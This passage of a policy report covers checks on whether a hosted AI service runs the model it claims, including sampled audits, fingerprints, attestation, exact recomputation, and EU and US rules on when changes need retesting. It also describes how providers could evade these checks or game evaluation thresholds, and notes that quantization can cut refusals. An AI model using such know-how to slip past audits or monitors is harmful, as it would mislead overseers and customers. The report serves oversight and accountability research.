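| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

Single answers are harder to judge than these totals suggest. With a strict threshold, the system flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit answers and 42% to 99% of answers from a substitute model. Guo and colleagues estimate that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, but they extrapolated this rate from only a few thousand answers.

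An auditor who checks many answers can catch a dishonest provider even with a low detection rate. If the system detects only 1% of dishonest answers, auditing about 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of exposing a provider that cheats on 10% of requests.

Recording the probabilities slowed the servers by at most 1%. Computing the evidence for one audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but the provider has to do this for very few requests. The prototype computes this evidence inside an Intel trusted execution environment, although Guo and colleagues say their framework needs no trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted environment but would require much more computation.

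The prototype doesn't need special GPUs. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for trusted execution on an H100, which many providers could accept. But they note that only certain NVIDIA chips support it, which is a problem for a company like Anthropic that, according to Willison, now serves Claude on four families of chips.

IMMACULATE assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and does so to save money. An insider who altered the answers to one customer would probably go undetected.

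*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a sample of the calculation behind a single answer. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a small part for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B. But each check reveals some of the weights, and a small change outside the revealed part could go unnoticed.

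### Repeating the computation

Checking is harder because a model often gives different answers to the same request, even when the software always picks the most likely token. This happens because the number of requests a server handles together can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

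In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the software so that the order of calculations no longer depended on how many requests were being processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and an improved version of the consistent software took 42. The slowdown has since shrunk, at least in training. Thinking Machines reports a 5% slowdown in its production training runs, and DeepSeek describes its own as minimal.

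Solberg's whole-number model is also fully repeatable. It generated text slightly faster than an 8-bit model when serving one request. When serving 32, it generated text at 79% of the 8-bit model's speed and took 2.7 times as long to start answering.

If inference is repeatable, an auditor who has the weights can rerun a random sample of requests and check whether the answers match exactly. If a provider diverts 1% of its requests to another model, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one diverted request. The auditor needs compatible hardware, the same software, and a full record of each request, including the system prompt and the random seed. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust the auditor with the weights or let the auditor work on a secured machine. The provider also has to commit to its records before it knows which requests the auditor will pick.

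*TOPLOC* is a more tolerant check that works across different types of GPU. The server saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. Someone with the weights then recomputes those values and checks whether they are close enough to the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, the check detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, notes that a hardware error or a fault in the checking software could cause a mismatch even if nobody cheated. A dishonest provider could blame such errors for a mismatch caused by cheating, so the auditor and the provider should agree in advance how many mismatches would trigger an investigation.

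### A proposed format for the records

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for records of this kind. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual proposal, not a standard, and the March version expired on October 2.

It has five linked records, covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment and each answer. Every record after the first contains a hash of the previous one, so a customer could trace an answer back to the training data.

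The deployment record has fields for the weights' hash and a hardware attestation, but none for the system prompt, filters or router. The attestation is essential because a dishonest provider could otherwise put the tested model's hash in every signed answer while running another model.

| Approach | Who must cooperate | What the checker has to trust | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
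| Hardware attestation | Provider | Chip maker, measured software, physical security | About 20% on an H100, plus engineering | Anything outside the measured system |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Provider | Cryptography and the checking software | 41 to 94 times ordinary serving, per proved answer | Filters, routing and tools |
| IMMACULATE | Provider and a disguised auditor | Auditor, and Intel's hardware in the prototype | At most 1% of speed, plus 400 to 900 times per audited answer | Rare or targeted changes |
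| Exact recomputation | Provider and someone with the weights | Whoever repeats the work | About 5% in training to 60% in an early serving test, plus the reruns | Requests missing from the records, and the cause of a mismatch |
| Signed answers without attestation | Provider | Provider | Small | That the signer used the named model |

For an open model, recomputation is probably the best choice, because anyone can get the weights and rerun a few hundred requests. For a closed model, attestation is the only approach in the table that could cover the system prompt, filters and router for every answer with modest overhead. A provider could also have an outside auditor occasionally rerun requests, so that an attacker who had broken the hardware's protections would still risk being caught.

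## Which changes after release call for new tests or disclosure?

A hosted model can change several times a week and a full round of safety tests can take weeks, so no company could repeat every test after every change. Urgent repairs, like OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, shouldn't have to wait for tests.

A workable rule has to separate the few changes that need new tests from the larger number that need only an announcement. Laws in the European Union and three US states try to do this, mostly with words such as "substantially" and "materially" that leave companies to decide which changes count.

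### What the laws require

| Text | Words that trigger a duty | Definition | What the duty applies to | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | "significant change" | Presumed above a third of the original training compute | A model that another company modifies | That company takes on a provider's duties for its modification |
| EU code of practice | Safety justification "materially undermined" | Examples, but no numbers | A model, with some attention to the system around it | New risk assessment and an updated report to the regulator |
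| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | "substantially modified version" | None | A frontier model | Public report by the time of release |

The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, mainly high-risk ones such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, the Act doesn't specify what kind of change creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under these guidelines, anything the original developer later does to a model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's life.

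The European Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). It generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, and otherwise judges case by case. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

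This spares small companies from paperwork meant for large developers. But the amount of computing a change takes is a poor measure of how much it alters a model's behavior. Kadadekar found that quantization, which takes almost no computing compared with training, can sharply reduce a model's refusals.

The most detailed rules for original developers are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", though signatories are supposed to consider the surrounding software when they assess a model. Before release, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially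 undermined this explanation.

The code's examples of reasons to update the report include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer, if they materially change what the model can or tends to do. A serious incident or evidence that the original tests were misleading can also be a reason. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the company has to complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the change, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. It also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

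Companies can't know whether a change is material until they have run some tests. The code partly solves this by having each company run lighter, often automated tests at certain points, such as after a set time or when more people get access. Worrying results then lead to a deeper assessment. This is probably the most useful part of the code for a service that changes often, but each company chooses the points at which it tests.

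The Model Report must describe the versions on the market, provide the system prompt and, when updated, include a dated list of changes. The AI Office could therefore trace a tested model much further than outsiders can, although the report doesn't have to include a hash. The public gets at most a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Three state laws with the same undefined words

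California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define that phrase. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million in effect write their own definition, because they must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report.

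The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same phrase as California's law, "substantially modified", and also leaves it undefined. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed in December 2025 did not require a transparency report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law took this requirement from California's. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York's new AI office can write rules to implement the law, so it could define the phrase. California requires an annual review of three of its definitions, including "frontier model", but the review doesn't cover "substantially modified".

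It's also unclear whether a system prompt or filter is part of the "model" under California and New York law, and a company could honestly read the laws either way. Both define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include prompts and filters. But they identify a frontier model by the computing used to train it, which suggests that "model" means the weights.

SB 53 requires a company to disclose a substantially modified model, but to give a justification only when it makes a "material modification" to its safety framework. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the law more broadly, as requiring companies to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" of an AI system. The law doesn't define "substantially modified," and DLA Piper (2025) notes that it doesn't define "material modification" either. A different California law applies to a "substantial modification"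 of a generative AI system or service, according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, but it concerns documentation of the training data.

A company could publish every report these laws require and still leave outsiders unable to match a test to the model they use. The reports must include the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but none of the three laws requires a snapshot identifier or a hash. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires those summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". That makes them easier to compare, but a program reading a summary about "Larch" still can't tell which version the developer tested.

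Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the transparency rules. The auditor doesn't have to test any models, but could review a year of internal change records and ask why the company treated, say, only two of 300 updates as substantial, which no outsider can do now.

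The state laws also cover few unauthorized changes to a model. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights only if the modification results in death or bodily injury. If an employee secretly swapped Larch's weights for a week and nobody got hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the swap on that ground. Signatories of the EU code have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. That might cover a swap by an intruder, but the code doesn't mention that case.

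### What companies promise

In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties make a precise promise more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping the definition of "substantially modified" vague. New York's law, however, requires companies to describe their approach "in detail".

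Developers' frameworks have mostly called for new tests when models become more capable. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing, which adjusts for better training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covered major changes in how it deployed an existing model, such as releasing the weights, if its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. Both companies revise these rules often.

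An increase in ability is a sensible trigger for new tests or disclosure when the danger comes from what a model can do at its worst. But a rule based on ability alone would miss a quantized model that stops refusing harmful requests, or a chatbot with a badly edited system prompt, because neither has become more capable.

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The early review matters because staff may give a model access to internal systems months before customers can use it. But the reviews are tied to the stages a new model goes through, so the rule offers less guidance on later updates to a model that is already public.

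Some narrower promises fit updates better. Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and OpenAI has promised to announce even small updates. Both companies made these promises in response to particular failures, and Anthropic's doesn't cover other products or other parts of the service.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms like "material change" with three triggers, each linked to a different duty.

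| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a set of ability tests shift beyond a threshold, refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

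The component trigger requires no judgment about whether a change matters, so a provider can't avoid disclosure by calling an edit minor. It also applies to the parts of a service that have caused many of the known failures and that existing laws mostly don't cover. The other two triggers depend on test results, so the provider has to run at least a short test after each change to find out whether a long one is required.

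Abraham and Bucknall give no firm thresholds, and choosing them is harder than it looks. Suppose Larch refuses 95% of harmful requests and its developer tests it daily. With 1,000 requests per test, two tests of the same unchanged model will typically differ by about one percentage point:

√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0097

The table shows how often different thresholds would raise an alarm if this kind of chance were the only source of error. An alarm goes off when refusals rise or fall by more than the threshold.

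| Requests per test | Threshold | False alarms per year | Chance of catching a real 2-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 points | About 15 | About 50% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | About 1 | About 17% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

If each alarm led to weeks of testing, 15 false alarms a year would be unworkable, and the company would soon look for ways to ignore them. A larger test solves most of the problem, and running 10,000 short requests costs a large provider very little. The developer also has to compare each version with the last one that went through a full evaluation. If it compared Larch only with the previous day's version, ten changes that each cut refusals by half a point would never cross a one-point threshold, even though they add up to five points.

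Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies can game any threshold by tuning a model to do well on the official tests while its behavior changes elsewhere. Even honest engineers will produce much the same result if they fix only the problems the tests reveal. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which they expect to reduce but not eliminate the problem.

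Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to object to the cost and the extra exposure to audits. Aircraft and drug makers already follow formal rules about which changes they must disclose or retest. Abraham and Bucknall claim only that such rules can coexist with fast-moving technology, not that AI poses the same risks. But a chatbot changes far more often than an aircraft, so the comparison supports having rules for when a change requires disclosure or new tests more than it supports any particular level of testing.

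The triggers would be hard to enforce if outsiders couldn't check them, so Abraham and Bucknall pair them with their proposed safe harbor, which would legally protect good-faith testers. They point to similar protections in copyright law and for whistleblowers. The EU code already has a limited version. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But signatories set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the promise may not protect a customer who runs tests without asking.

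### Four changes to a live service

The table applies these rules to four changes that Larch's developer might make, assuming the developer is large and has signed the EU code.

| Change | EU code | State laws | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line edit to the system prompt | Nothing at once, unless it materially affects systemic risk | Probably nothing | Disclose the edit |
| Serving at 8 bits instead of 16 | Nothing at once, unless it materially affects systemic risk | Unclear | Nothing, unless test results cross a threshold |
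| New safety filter | Probably nothing at once | Probably nothing | Disclose the filter, and perhaps repeat the full evaluation |
| New checkpoint under the old name | Full assessment and updated report before release, if the change is material | Public report, if the developer considers the change substantial | Full evaluation or updated documentation, if results cross a threshold |

The AI Office should have a copy of Larch's system prompt in the Model Report, but the code doesn't clearly require the developer to send a new copy after every edit. The developer would decide whether an edit could wait for the next scheduled update or needed a full assessment first. Telling Larch to be more concise could wait, but telling it to answer all chemistry questions might require the assessment. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,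 or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so they almost certainly wouldn't cover an edit like the one that made Grok ignore criticism of Musk and Trump. Under the component trigger, xAI would have had to disclose that edit whatever its effect.

**The move to 8 bits.** Larch's weights change, so the developer has modified the model, but nothing in the state laws indicates whether the modification is substantial. If test results barely change, most developers would reasonably conclude that the modification isn't substantial. The three triggers have a gap here because the list of components doesn't include numerical precision. A provider could switch to 8 bits without telling anyone, as long as its tests showed no large difference.

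The rules are weakest when an outside host switches to the 8-bit version. The state laws apply to whoever trained the model, so they don't cover the host. Under the EU guidelines, the host almost certainly wouldn't become a provider, because quantization uses so little computing. The original developer may not know that the 8-bit version exists. So a host could serve a version that refuses far fewer harmful requests, and none of these rules would clearly require anyone to test it.

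A new filter that only blocks additional harmful requests doesn't undermine the case that Larch is safe, so the EU code gives the developer no reason to delay the filter. If the developer added it because of a serious incident, the incident may require an updated report, but the developer can add the filter first and update the report within a reasonable time. It's less clear what happens when a new filter replaces an old one. The replacement might block more cyberattacks but miss some biology questions that the old filter caught, so the developer would need to test both areas before relying on it.

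Read literally, the capability trigger would penalize a developer for adding a filter that works well. A large increase in refusals on the fixed safety test is a significant change, so it would require a full evaluation, just as a large decrease would. Some testing is reasonable, since the filter may also block harmless requests, but the rule should let the developer turn the filter on before finishing the tests. It should also let the developer disclose the new filter without explaining how it works, because those details could help attackers get around it.

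**The new checkpoint.** For EU purposes, a further-trained Larch is still the same model, however different it is. The developer doesn't have to rename it, but the code lists further training as an example of a change that may require a new assessment. If one is required, the developer has to finish it before release and give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

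This is also the clearest example of a "substantially modified version" under the state laws. But a developer that expects only a subtle difference, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, might not publish anything.

The three triggers would work better here if Abraham and Bucknall added the weights to their list of components. Under their version, a provider must disclose a changed line in the system prompt but can replace every weight without disclosure if the test results stay within the thresholds. With weights and numerical precision on the list, users would at least learn that the model behind the name had changed, and outside testers would know when to repeat their tests.
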